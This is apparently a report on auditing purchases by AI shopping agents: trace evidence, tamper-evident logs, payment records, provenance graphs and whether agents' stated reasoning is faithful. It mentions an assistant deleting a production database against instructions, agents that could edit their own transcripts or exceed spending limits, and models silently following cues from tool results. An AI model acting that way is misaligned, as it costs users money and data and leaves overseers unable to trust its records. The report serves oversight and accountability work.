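The upper entry is the model's request, and the lower one is the shop's reply. A reviewer can match them by the identifier `call_41`, which appears in both. They show that the agent submitted a checkout for $318 and that the shop accepted it. The reviewer would have to look at earlier results or the merchant's signed checkout to see what was in the basket. The two entries also don't show whether the $250 limit was in the model's context.

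OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what it leaves behind. They installed a version from February 2026 on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. Most of the evidence lay in one hidden folder in the user's home directory:

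- Session transcripts hold the messages, the tool calls and results, and any reasoning text that the model's provider returned.
- Workspace files hold the agent's persona, its notes about the user and its saved memories.
- A settings file and its backups show the chosen model and permissions, including earlier choices.
- Separate files list scheduled jobs and tasks that the agent passed to sub-agents.

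OpenClaw does not store the context it assembled for the model. A reviewer has to approximate it from the transcript, the settings and the memory files, which may have changed since the purchase. If the agent read or edited a memory file, the transcript preserves the file's contents at that time, but it does not record changes the user made in a text editor. The transcript also marks each point where OpenClaw condensed the conversation, so the reviewer would at least know when the user's limits could have disappeared from the context.

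When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the parent agent's instructions as messages from the user. A reviewer who read only that transcript might conclude that the user had asked for an ink plan. The parent's transcript shows where the instruction came from, because it records the call that started the sub-agent, including the task and the new session's identifier.

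A transcript may also contain more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw hides the reasoning and tool details from the chat. If the printer transcript included "this plan renews monthly", that would not prove that the user had read it.

Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically on every run, even when they fixed every setting they controlled. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who searched only the scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the request.

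These findings concern one assistant on one operating system, and the assistant's code was changing quickly during the study. Other agent software may leave much less. An earlier investigation of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, recovered no structured record of tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert say their results differ partly because the earlier investigators did not treat such records as a category of evidence, and partly because AutoGen had phased out its runtime logging.

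### How much six trace formats preserve

The pilot study *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, May 2026) compared traces from different vendors on a common scale. One program checked whether it could recover seven properties of a decision from an example trace in each of six formats: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's Claude tool use, OpenAI's Agents SDK, the OpenTelemetry format that Google's Vertex Agent Engine exports, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

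| Property | Fully recovered | Formats that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 of 6 | MCP (partial) |
| Policy that applied | 3 of 6 | Anthropic, OpenTelemetry, MCP |
| Identity of the operator | 5 of 6 | MCP |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 5 of 6 | OpenTelemetry |
| Model's reasoning | 0 of 6 | All |
| Action taken | 6 of 6 | None |
| State after the action | 3 of 6 | LangSmith, OpenTelemetry, MCP (partial) |

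A fully recovered property counted as one point and a partly recovered one as half. Bedrock and OpenAI each scored six points out of seven, or 85.7%. LangSmith and Anthropic each scored 71.4%, and OpenTelemetry and MCP each scored 42.9%.

The percentages reflect the examples more than the vendors. Each format had a single example, written by hand to demonstrate the program, with placeholder values instead of real data. Solozobov designed the list of properties, wrote the program and classified the results without a second annotator. The Bedrock example happens to include a step naming the policy in force, "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, Bedrock's score would have fallen to 71.4%. Solozobov expects that real traces could score higher, because companies add their own fields, or lower, because they remove sensitive ones.

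The results for actions and reasoning are more informative because they were the same in every format. An agent's action has to leave the model as a structured request, so any working trace is likely to contain it. The model's reasoning appears in the trace only if the provider releases it. A reviewer may find some reasoning even though the pilot found none. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves the full reasoning text when a model returns it. The providers of current Claude and Gemini models return summaries and encrypted data instead, although the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash were detailed enough to be useful.

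Solozobov applied the same program to a real incident from July 2025, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. From public reports, he could recover the deletion and whom the assistant was working for, but not the policy that applied or the limits of the assistant's authority. This reconstruction also scored 42.9%. Replit's internal logs may contain more information.

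Several vendors build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the details of each model call and tool call, so a company can read traces from different vendors with the same tools. According to Solozobov, the conventions do not require developers to record the policy behind an action, the agent's authority or the state afterwards, though developers can add them. Ren and colleagues note that the conventions also lack financial details, such as when a price was valid or the intent behind an order. They cite research in which such traces were much better for detecting a failure than for finding where it began.

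Research on trading agents has similar gaps. Ren and colleagues surveyed published studies for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete studies recorded only three. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the links from orders to purposes. A design called Authority-Inference Separation kept approvals, the policy version and the links, but not the reasoning. Reasoning text and time-stamped inputs were the most common records. The survey covers only published research, so trading firms may keep fuller records in private.

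An agent's memory is especially easy to overlook. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads a false headline about the chip maker NVIDIA on Day 1, saves the belief that the company's outlook is positive, and buys shares on Day 3 and Day 5. A log of Day 5 alone would show a purchase based on a positive outlook. To find the headline, a reviewer needs a record of when the agent saved the belief, where it came from and which later orders used it. An outdated note about office supplies could affect the printer order in the same way, long after the conversation that produced it.

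### Altered and missing entries

A detailed log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. OpenClaw's runtime log records the start and end of each tool call under the same identifier as the transcript, so investigators can compare the two. Gruber and Hilgert advise looking for calls that appear in the runtime log but not in the transcript, since such a gap can mean that someone tampered with the transcript. The time for this check is limited because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Transcripts of deleted conversations last longer because OpenClaw renames them instead of erasing them.

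OpenClaw agents can run commands on the computer that stores their transcripts, so an agent without further restrictions may be able to edit them. By the standard of Ren and colleagues, those transcripts would then be no better than the agent's own account. Separate software can prevent this by writing the log to a place where the agent doesn't have permission to change it.

Write-once storage goes further: it prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry. Ren and colleagues point to American rules for broker-dealers, which allow either this kind of storage or an audit trail from which a firm can recreate the original of an altered record. Both methods protect an entry only after it is stored.

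A hash chain makes changes detectable instead of preventing them. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the usual construction, in which each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes the fifth of ten entries, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the five after it. Removing the last two entries leaves a valid chain of eight, so a reviewer needs a copy of the latest fingerprint, kept outside the log, to notice the loss. An operator who controls the whole log could also change an entry and recompute its fingerprint and all later ones without being detected, unless an outsider holds the original of one of those fingerprints.

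In Shaw's example of a missing entry, an agent asks to refund $450, the control software allows it, and the agent sends the refund. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. When it restarts, the chain passes verification but contains no record of the refund.

Oathpost, the system that Shaw tested, avoids this by checking each tool call against the operator's policy and permanently saving the decision before replying. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error, and a client that the operator has set to "fail closed" does not run the call. Shaw subjected Oathpost to 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage, and compared the decisions each client had received with those in the chain. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, clients received 125,112 decisions, all of which were in the chain. Shaw then let the database confirm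 writes before they reached the disk. Crashes in five runs lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but all five chains still passed verification.

An entry in such a chain shows that the software made a decision, not that the agent acted on it. In Shaw's tests, the chain contained decisions for 287 requests that received no answer. Another 4,548 answers came after two seconds, when Oathpost's client software stops waiting. A reviewer who finds "allowed" beside the printer order still needs the shop's reply or a receipt to know that the purchase went through.

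The rule slows each decision. At 20 decisions per second, saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45%. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. The rate is limited because each organisation's chain accepts one entry at a time. Four organisations with separate chains completed about three times as many decisions as one.

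Most of the delay came from messages to the database and from preparing the entry, not from the disk. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision per second. All the measurements come from one laptop, and Shaw built both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The delay would hardly matter for a household agent that places a few orders a week, but a company whose agents make hundreds of tool calls per second would have to spread the calls over several chains or redesign the step that saves the record.

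The other drawback of this rule is that an agent cannot buy anything while the log is down. When Shaw crashed the database for 20 seconds of each 75-second run, Oathpost refused about a quarter of all requests. An operator can reduce the disruption by blocking only some tools. Shaw describes a prototype, Tracekit, that blocks some classes of tool while its recorder is unavailable and lets others run, with a signed note of the gap afterwards. A shopping agent could then keep comparing printers during an outage but could not pay for one.

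Many systems instead allow records to go missing. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for enforcing rules, discards its oldest unsent log entries when its memory buffer is full. The developers of a gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in real use. Even Oathpost lets calls run during an outage by default, leaving only a marker on the client's machine. A reviewer should find out which setting was in force before treating a missing entry as proof that nothing happened. A call that never passed through the recording software is not logged under any setting, but a payment made that way would still appear in the bank's records.

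### The privacy objection

A full trace of a purchase may include the user's address, private messages the agent read for context, and products the user looked at but did not buy. Ezell and colleagues accept this as a serious objection to keeping complete logs. Privacy laws and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from storing some of this material or giving it to an investigator. Companies are also unsure what they might be liable for if they document an incident in detail, which gives them a reason to record less.

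Their main reply is to separate what a company keeps from what it discloses. An incident report would contain a redacted log, or only the parts that reveal nothing about the user, such as a shop's error message. The company would keep the complete log for a limited time and show it to investigators if needed. For the printer order, a redacted log could include the two limits, the basket and the shop's description of the plan without the user's name or address. Redaction is harder when the private material is the likely cause of the incident, as with an old memory about the user's office.

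Ezell and colleagues also propose a standard retention period that a company can extend once an investigation begins. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. A user who first notices a charge on a monthly card statement may complain after a 30-day log has been deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, even before anyone reports one, such as for agents with access to accounts for online purchases. This would give payment reviewers more time, but companies would also keep detailed records about many people whose purchases went well.

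A provider can delete private text on schedule without breaking a hash chain if it stores the text separately and puts only the text's fingerprint in the chain. If the chain held the text itself, nobody could recompute the entry's fingerprint after the text was deleted. A later reviewer could confirm that the entry existed but could not read the deleted text.

Restricting access to a few authorised people protects users but limits who can check the findings. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical skill to interpret the full records, while outside experts who have that skill may not be allowed to see them. They suggest publishing part of the data or regular summaries of incident trends, so that private investigations remain open to some public scrutiny.

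The objection is hardest to answer for customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these to approved customers and, by default, do not store their inputs and outputs. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict conditions for approving such customers. These may keep out people who intend to misuse an agent, but they would not help a reviewer explain an honest mistake. If the printer order had gone through such an account, the reviewer would have to rely on logs the customer had kept, along with the mandates and receipts.

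## Linking the agent's record to the payment record

An agent's trace and a payment receipt can both be accurate and still not explain a purchase, because nothing connects them. Luitel gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 without buying one, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. None of these companies can show from its own records that the charge came from that task.

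Luitel ran into the same problem in doctoral research that followed organisations through years of data breach records. If an organisation's identifier changed between records, its history split into several incomplete ones. In an agent purchase, the retailer may identify the agent's provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may record the same customer under a different identifier.

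### Five requirements for a connected record

According to Luitel, a connected chain of evidence needs:

1. a verifiable tie between the user's account, the agent at a particular time, and the task
2. limits specific to that task
3. a verifiable link between the records of the whole transaction
4. a check before each action
5. records that reveal any later change.

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026), a reprint of Luitel's article, describes how a purchase could be linked to the user's original request. The provider would keep that request and turn it into rules that other companies can enforce. In the example of an agent shopping for a shirt, the rules would be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve the rules, and the provider would sign a record naming the account, the agent,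 the task and the rules. Every request would then carry a random task reference, which each company would store. At checkout, the retailer would compare the purchase with the signed rules and refuse the order because they forbid buying.

The agent's authority comes from the signed rules, not from the task reference, which is a number anyone could copy. A shared number would let companies follow a user from one service to another, so Luitel wants it to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

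In the printer case, a reviewer with such a record would find the user's "$250 delivered" beside a rule allowing $350. The reviewer could then use the task reference to find the merchant's order and the charge. AP2 meets some of the five requirements but has no such shared reference. Luitel notes that the AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies either.

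### From the conversation to the bank statement

Without a shared task reference, a reviewer has to work from one identifier to the next. For a card purchase under AP2, the steps are:

| Identifier | Issuer | Where the link tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (session) identifier | Agent's software | Sub-agents or add-ons label their calls differently |
| Trace identifier | Agent's software | The shop's server starts a separate trace |
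| Tool-call identifier | Model provider | It stays inside the agent's trace |
| Checkout number and hash | Merchant, which signs the checkout | The agent's log omits the checkout |
| Payment identifier | Payment processor | The receipt never reaches the agent's log |
| Confirmation numbers | Processor and card network | AP2 makes them optional |
| Settlement entry | Banks | A partial charge or refund changes the amount |

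Links can break before the agent contacts a shop. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the website software Drupal, describes how Drupal's AI tools group related calls by undocumented prefixes. One update introduced a prefix that none of the existing monitoring tools could read. The proposal would replace the prefixes with OpenTelemetry's standard conversation identifier.

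The agent's software can pass the trace identifier to a shop's server by sending it with the tool call. The Model Context Protocol documents where to put the identifier and fixes the field names, because using different names would break the link. According to Langfuse's *MCP tracing*, the two sides produce separate traces unless someone sets up the link, and separate traces suit cases where different teams manage the two sides. That includes an agent shopping at an unrelated merchant.

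The most fragile link is between the tool call and the merchant's checkout. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard fields for the conversation, the agent and the tool call, but none for an order or payment number, so a reviewer depends on that number appearing in the tool call's arguments or result. In the invented trace of the printer order, `call_41` includes the checkout number `c-1093`. The reviewer can ask the merchant for the signed checkout with that number and follow AP2's hashes to the processor's receipt, which should lead to the bank entry.

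If the agent had instead placed the order by clicking a button in a browser, the tool call's arguments might contain only the position of the click. The reviewer would have to find the payment by matching the merchant, the amount and the time. Suppose the shop sells this bundle for $318 about 30 times an hour. A four-minute search window centered on the click would return two other people's orders on average. The user's name or card would narrow the search, if the reviewer could obtain it.

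The `transaction_id` field in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a misleading name. It is the hash of the checkout, so it exists before any money moves, and two attempts to pay for one checkout would share it. A reviewer looking for duplicate charges should therefore count the payment identifiers on successful receipts. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* suggests that parties could one day use `transaction_id` to request the matching Checkout Mandate automatically, but it does not define such a service.

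The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* ties the payment token to a checkout session, a merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. In the example in Worldpay's *ACP delegate session*, the merchant's request to the processor contains this token and the merchant's order number, but no trace identifier. A reviewer who starts from the order number would need the merchant to identify the matching checkout session.

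### Retries and duplicate charges

When a connection fails after an agent has sent a payment, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and sending it again risks a second charge. Payment companies deal with this through idempotency keys, which make a repeated request count only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the software sending the payment generates a unique key and attaches it to the request. If Stripe receives the same key again, it returns the saved response to the first request instead of charging the card again, or returns an error if the details of the request have changed.

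The number of successes in an agent's trace may therefore differ from the number of charges. The following cases apply to the first version of Stripe's interface, described in Stripe's *Advanced error handling*:

| What the trace contains | Number of charges | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout and no retry | None or one | Look up the payment at Stripe |
| Two successes with the same key, soon after each other | One | Stripe marks the second response as a replay |
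| Two successes with different keys | Usually two | Compare the payment numbers |
| The same server error twice, with the same key | None or one | Look up the payment, since Stripe repeats the saved error |

In the last case, Stripe may later complete the operation while recovering from its own fault, but the saved error does not change. An agent could truthfully report that the payment had failed twice, and the user could still find a charge. Stripe advises developers to attach their own identifier to each payment so that they can match a payment they hear about only later. Using the tool-call identifier would also let a reviewer go directly from the charge to the trace.

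The key protects an agent's user only if repeated calls for the same purchase use the same key. If the scaffold creates a random key for each tool call, and the model calls the payment tool again after a timeout, the new call gets a new key and Stripe treats it as a new payment. Stripe suggests deriving the key from something stable, such as the shopping cart's number, so that a second call for the same cart would have the same key. Even this would fail if the agent built a new cart with the same printer in it.

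Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and for 30 days in version 2, while Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. If an agent resumed a stalled task after three days and reused its old key, some companies would recognise the payment as a repeat and others might charge again. Stripe tells developers who still don't know the outcome after 24 hours to stop retrying until they have found out what happened.

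Under AP2, an agent may not present another open mandate, which is a type of permission, until it has received a rejection of the previous one (*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*). If a request times out before the agent receives the reply, the agent should therefore wait.

None of these measures helps when the agent agrees to pay twice, as agents often did in the purchasing test by Chen and colleagues. An idempotency key would not have stopped those payments, because each was a new request. A reviewer who finds different keys can infer that the software treated the payments as separate operations. The trace may then show whether the model had the first receipt in its context when it paid again.

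### Partial charges, refunds and clocks

A card payment often produces several entries. ACI Worldwide's *API Reference* distinguishes a preauthorisation, which reserves an amount, from a capture, which collects it. A merchant that charges for goods as they ship might reserve $318, collect $229 for the printer, and then collect $89 for the ink plan a week later. A reviewer who searched the bank statement for $318 would find no matching charge.

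Later corrections can hide the original fault. With ACI Worldwide, a refund leaves two bookings on the customer's statement, the charge and the repayment. A reversal, possible only for a limited time, leaves none. If the shop refunded the ink plan, the user's net cost would be $229, below the $250 ceiling, but the agent would still have broken the instruction. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes separate messages that report refunds and deliveries after an order. The agent may have finished its task by then, so its trace would end with a successful order for $318. AP2's Payment Receipt does not cover these changes either, since its only statuses are success and error.

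When a reviewer merges records from several companies, differences between their clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. AP2 stores times in whole seconds, and in its sample mandates the agent signs the closed mandate 13 seconds after the open one is created. If the two computers' clocks differed by 20 seconds, the closed mandate could appear older than the open mandate it relies on. The hashes would still give the right order, because nobody can include the hash of a document that does not exist yet.

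A reviewer can sometimes measure the difference between two clocks. Suppose the agent sends the printer order at 14:03:20 and receives the answer at 14:03:22, but the merchant's record of the order is timed 14:03:51. The merchant must have written its record after the agent sent the order and before the agent received the answer, so the merchant's clock is between 29 and 31 seconds ahead of the agent's. That difference would matter if the user had sent a message raising the budget at about the time the agent placed the order. Logging delays are a separate problem. In *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system for reconstructing agents' decisions, each record can include both the time of the event and the time the system received the record.

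### Shared credentials and old permissions

If several agents use the same stored card or account key, the bank's entry will look the same whichever of them paid. A user might have one agent for household shopping and another for office supplies, and the bank could not tell the reviewer which one bought a printer. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, argue that each running agent needs its own registered identity, with a named person responsible for it, because a key shows only which credential was used.

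They also examined how much an outsider can learn from payment records alone. They collected 1,700 recent transactions on Base, a public blockchain, from addresses associated with the x402 payment protocol, and kept 1,193 that matched a particular format for authorised transfers. The records contained the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and the period in which each authorisation was valid. The records did not show who controlled the 173 paying addresses, whether an agent had started the payment, or whether the buyer had received anything. The sample was small and not random, but the format itself does not include this missing information.

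A valid credential may also be much older than the task. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to an account without sharing their password. The application receives an access token and presents it each time it uses the account. In the shirt example, the user might have approved access weeks earlier, and the token would still permit a purchase that the new instruction forbids. Luitel points out that the retailer sees only a usable token, while the agent's provider holds the restriction.

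The remedy is to give the agent permission for one task instead of the whole account, a principle that *SoK* traces through several older designs for delegating access. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts an hour. A short-lived mandate would have left a reviewer fewer tasks to consider as the source of the charge, but it would not have prevented the printer order, which the agent could have placed within minutes.

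### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph can show how several pieces of information fed into one decision, whereas a list of matching identifiers only connects records in a line. Each node is a thing or an event, such as a message, web page, tool call or payment, and each link records a relationship, such as "used" or "produced". In the printer case, a reviewer could start at the $350 ceiling and follow the links back to the draft mandate, and from there to the user's message, the saved note and the shop's page.

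Pang and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two purchasing decisions that would look identical in a log of outcomes because both end in "approve". In one, the agent reads a current warning about a supplier, applies the valid policy, confirms the budget and passes its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the warning is out of date, the budget check times out and someone approves the purchase informally.

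Their graph keeps the agent's recommendation separate from the act that commits the money, and links that act to whoever had the authority for it. A decision counts as reconstructable if a program can trace from the commitment to the required evidence, policy, agent or tool call, and authority, and to the outcome or a note that it is pending. The dates, versions and conditions of these records must also fit. This last test excludes records that are valid but irrelevant. For example, the user's old note about office supplies might be authentic and unedited but have no bearing on the purchase of a home printer.

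Pang and colleagues judge that no ordinary type of record covers all of this. Workflow logs are good for the stages of a process, agent traces for tool calls, and provenance records for versions of evidence, but all three are partial or weak on who authorised the action.

The researchers tested the graph on public logs of corporate purchasing and travel. These logs contain no AI agents, so the researchers added the missing details, such as grants of authority. In one test on 5,000 travel cases, every case had a complete path to a human approval, but no case did when the researchers left the approvers' identities unresolved. A single mismatched identifier can therefore remove the evidence of authority from every case.

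The researchers made seven kinds of change to each of 40 travel cases, giving 280 altered cases, and had a detector classify each change using only the graph. The most useful result for a reviewer is that the detector treated missing evidence as a sign that nothing was wrong, classing all 40 unobserved tool timeouts as benign. The correct answer was "unresolved", because the graph had no record of the tool's state and so could not show what the timeout had done.

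A further test measured which additional records would help. It used 300 altered cases, 90 of them unresolved:

| Information available | Unresolved cases found |
|---|---|
| Graph only | 0 of 90 |
| Graph and the recorded state of each tool | 60 of 90 |
| Graph, tool states and results of later checks | 90 of 90 |

The researchers planted the results of the later checks themselves, so the perfect score shows how useful such results are when recorded, but not how often a real system would have them. The set also contained no cases in their most serious category. The log for the printer order should therefore record whether each tool answered, including the tool that checks the basket against the user's limits. If that check timed out and left no entry, the graph could look the same as if the agent had never needed it.

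### A one-time token for each order

Provenance graphs assemble the links after the event, whereas Authority-Inference Separation, the design by Gong and colleagues, creates them before the payment. The model can propose a payment but cannot make one. It fills in a structured form, called a financial action intent, with fields such as the amount, recipient, payment route, mandate and policy version. Separate software that contains no language model checks the form and returns either a token or a refusal, with a code giving the reason.

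The token works for one exact payment. In the paper's notation, I is the intent, h(I) its hash, τ the token, t the time and n the token's single-use number:

Execute(I, t) = 1 if and only if Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1, t < t_exp and n is unused

The payment software confirms that the token is genuine, belongs to this intent, has not expired and has not been used before. It makes the payment and marks the token's number as used in a single operation. Changing the recipient after approval would change the hash, and the payment would fail. A second attempt to send the payment would also fail, because the number would already be marked as used. This refusal would be visible, whereas an idempotency key would return the original response to the repeated request.

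Gong and colleagues tested the design on 36 unauthorised attempts and eight valid payments across four areas of finance. They compared it with an agent that had direct access to payments and with one whose surrounding software checked the rules beforehand but issued no token.

| | Direct access | Checks without a token | Authority-Inference Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised attempts accepted | 36 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
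| Valid payments accepted | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Undelivered orders marked complete | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The checks without a token stopped payments with excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates or missing approvals. They missed outdated policies, injected instructions, repeated payments, and changes to the recipient or payment route after the check. The new design also filled in all 13 fields that the researchers wanted in each record, including the mandate, the policy version, the decision and the outcome.

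These results show that the mechanism does what its rules require, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in use. The test used no live language model, and the researchers wrote both the system and the attacks. They expected scores of zero or 100% wherever a check was mandatory or absent. They did not test stolen keys or a compromised control system.

The design would probably have approved the printer order. The $318 total was within the signed limit, so the software would have issued a token and a code recording that the payment met the mandate. The code gives the control software's reason for allowing the payment, not the model's reasons for choosing the ink plan. The form has room for the model's rationale, but Gong and colleagues treat it as background for diagnosis and do not include it in the 13 fields they counted.

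Payments can bypass the system even when its records of approved payments are good. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to compare the records with every route by which money could leave. Ren and colleagues describe an invented share purchase in which the agent's books show 3,000 NVIDIA shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent's records were complete and consistent could miss the 200-share difference.

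### Sequence, authority and cause

If every identifier in the printer case matches, the reviewer can establish that the user wrote "$250", that the scaffold added the old office note to the context, that the model drafted a $350 mandate and that the user approved it. The graph would link the note to the draft because the note was in the model's context, but it would contain the same link if the model had ignored the note and taken the figure from the shop's page. Pang and colleagues therefore say that causality "requires its own evidence".

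The agent's written explanation can also be linked to the records. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends that an account of a trade cite the order number and a hash of the data snapshot from the system that executed it. It considers an account without these a summary, not an audit record. The citations would let a reviewer confirm that the agent was describing the right order and data. The explanation could still be wrong about where the $350 came from, attributing it to the office note when it had come from the shop.

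## Whether the agent's stated reasons explain its action

Suppose the agent in the printer case says the $350 ceiling came from the old office note. Experiments on agents give mixed evidence on how much a reviewer can rely on such an explanation. The reasoning a model writes just before it acts often steers the action, but it can omit or distort what led to the action. The answers a model gives later also change with the wording of the question.

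### Four kinds of stated reasons

A reviewer may find an agent's reasons in four kinds of text:

| Text | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the tool call | What the model considered and concluded before it acted | It may leave out something that influenced the model |
| Justification field sent with the call | The reason the agent put on record for this payment | The agent may write it to satisfy whoever checks the payment |
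| Provider's summary of hidden reasoning | The main steps of the reasoning | The reviewer cannot compare it with the original |
| Answer to a later question | How the model now interprets what happened | It depends on the question and on which records the model can see |

For the printer order, the reasoning might include "the plan can be cancelled at any time, so it isn't a subscription". The justification field might contain only "printer and supplies, within approved limit", and the provider's summary might describe a comparison of printers and ink costs. All three could come from the same run, but only the full reasoning would show that the agent mistakenly believed a plan it could cancel at any time wasn't a subscription.

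The position of a justification field also matters, because a language model writes its output in order. If the tool's format puts the reason after the amount, the model sets the amount at $318 before it writes the reason.

When a reviewer later asks the agent why it made a purchase, the model generates a new answer. Its only record of the purchase is what the software puts back into its context, which may not include its original reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat formats for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models remove earlier reasoning from the context by default. A model questioned in that format would have to infer its reasons from its own actions, much as the reviewer does.

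### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

Stated reasons are faithful if they are the reasons that produced the action, even if they are mistaken. If the model bought the ink plan because it wrongly believed that the plan was not a subscription, an explanation citing that belief is faithful. Stated reasons can also be true but unfaithful. The printer may have excellent reviews, as the agent says, but they may have had nothing to do with the choice.

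Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and observing whether the reasoning and the action change with it. They use three main methods:

- Planting a hint. The researchers add a cue that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning does not mention the cue, the reasoning has left out an influence.
- Altering the reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or replace it with filler. If the action stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part they changed.
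- Swapping the reasoning. They give the model reasoning written for a different situation and check whether the action fits the reasoning or the real situation.

A planted hint tests whether the reasoning leaves things out, while the other two methods test whether the reasoning affects the action. A model's reasoning can therefore do badly on the first test and well on the others. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes another method, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and run the model again.

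In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models acted on misleading cues without mentioning them, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. The same year, Lanham and colleagues shortened, paraphrased and corrupted models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported a similar problem in models trained to reason before they answer. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies. Agents also get much of their information from tools, which raises a problem the early tests did not cover.

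### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In the printer case, the user's limits came in a message, while the office note and the shop's page would have reached the model through its memory and tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this difference affects what a model discloses. They wrote 5,000 prompts, each with a sign of the user's preferences, such as a political leaning or level of expertise, and a question whose answer that preference could sway. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

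Earlier tests usually checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. Gema and colleagues looked for a stated decision to act on it, since a model can write "the user prefers X" and then argue for X as if on the merits. They calculated how often a model followed a preference silently:

silent share = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning includes an explicit decision to follow it. If F is 0.5 and V is 0.6, the silent share, meaning answers that follow the preference without such a decision in the reasoning, is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20% of all answers.

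All 15 open-weight models tested admitted following a preference less often when it came from a tool. The admission rate (V) fell by between 8 percentage points, for GLM 5.2, and 77, for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of cases in which models followed the preference silently was 3 to 21 points higher. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they read a summary of it.

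Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models, but in four of those mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. It widened the gap in four other models. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

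The questions concerned opinions rather than purchases, and the researchers wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them. The exact rates also depend on which language model graded the reasoning, although a second grader reproduced the main findings. Still, the gap appeared in every model tested. If the reasoning before the printer order never mentions the office note, that is weak evidence that the note had no effect.

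### Reasoning that steers the action

Swapping experiments show that an agent's reasoning can determine what it does, which makes omissions from that reasoning matter more. Mouseli and Moayedi gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the task of archiving unlocked files and leaving locked ones alone. Background events locked or unlocked files during the task. The agent was told which file had changed but not its new state, so it had to work that out from the history.

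For the swap, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had each model write its reasoning for both versions, then exchanged the two texts. Neither model ever moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it had written for that version.

| Number of pairs in which the agent moved the file | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
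| File locked, own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning from the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked, own reasoning | 45 | 41 |

The agents followed the supplied reasoning almost as if the file really were unlocked, even though they still had the correct history. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

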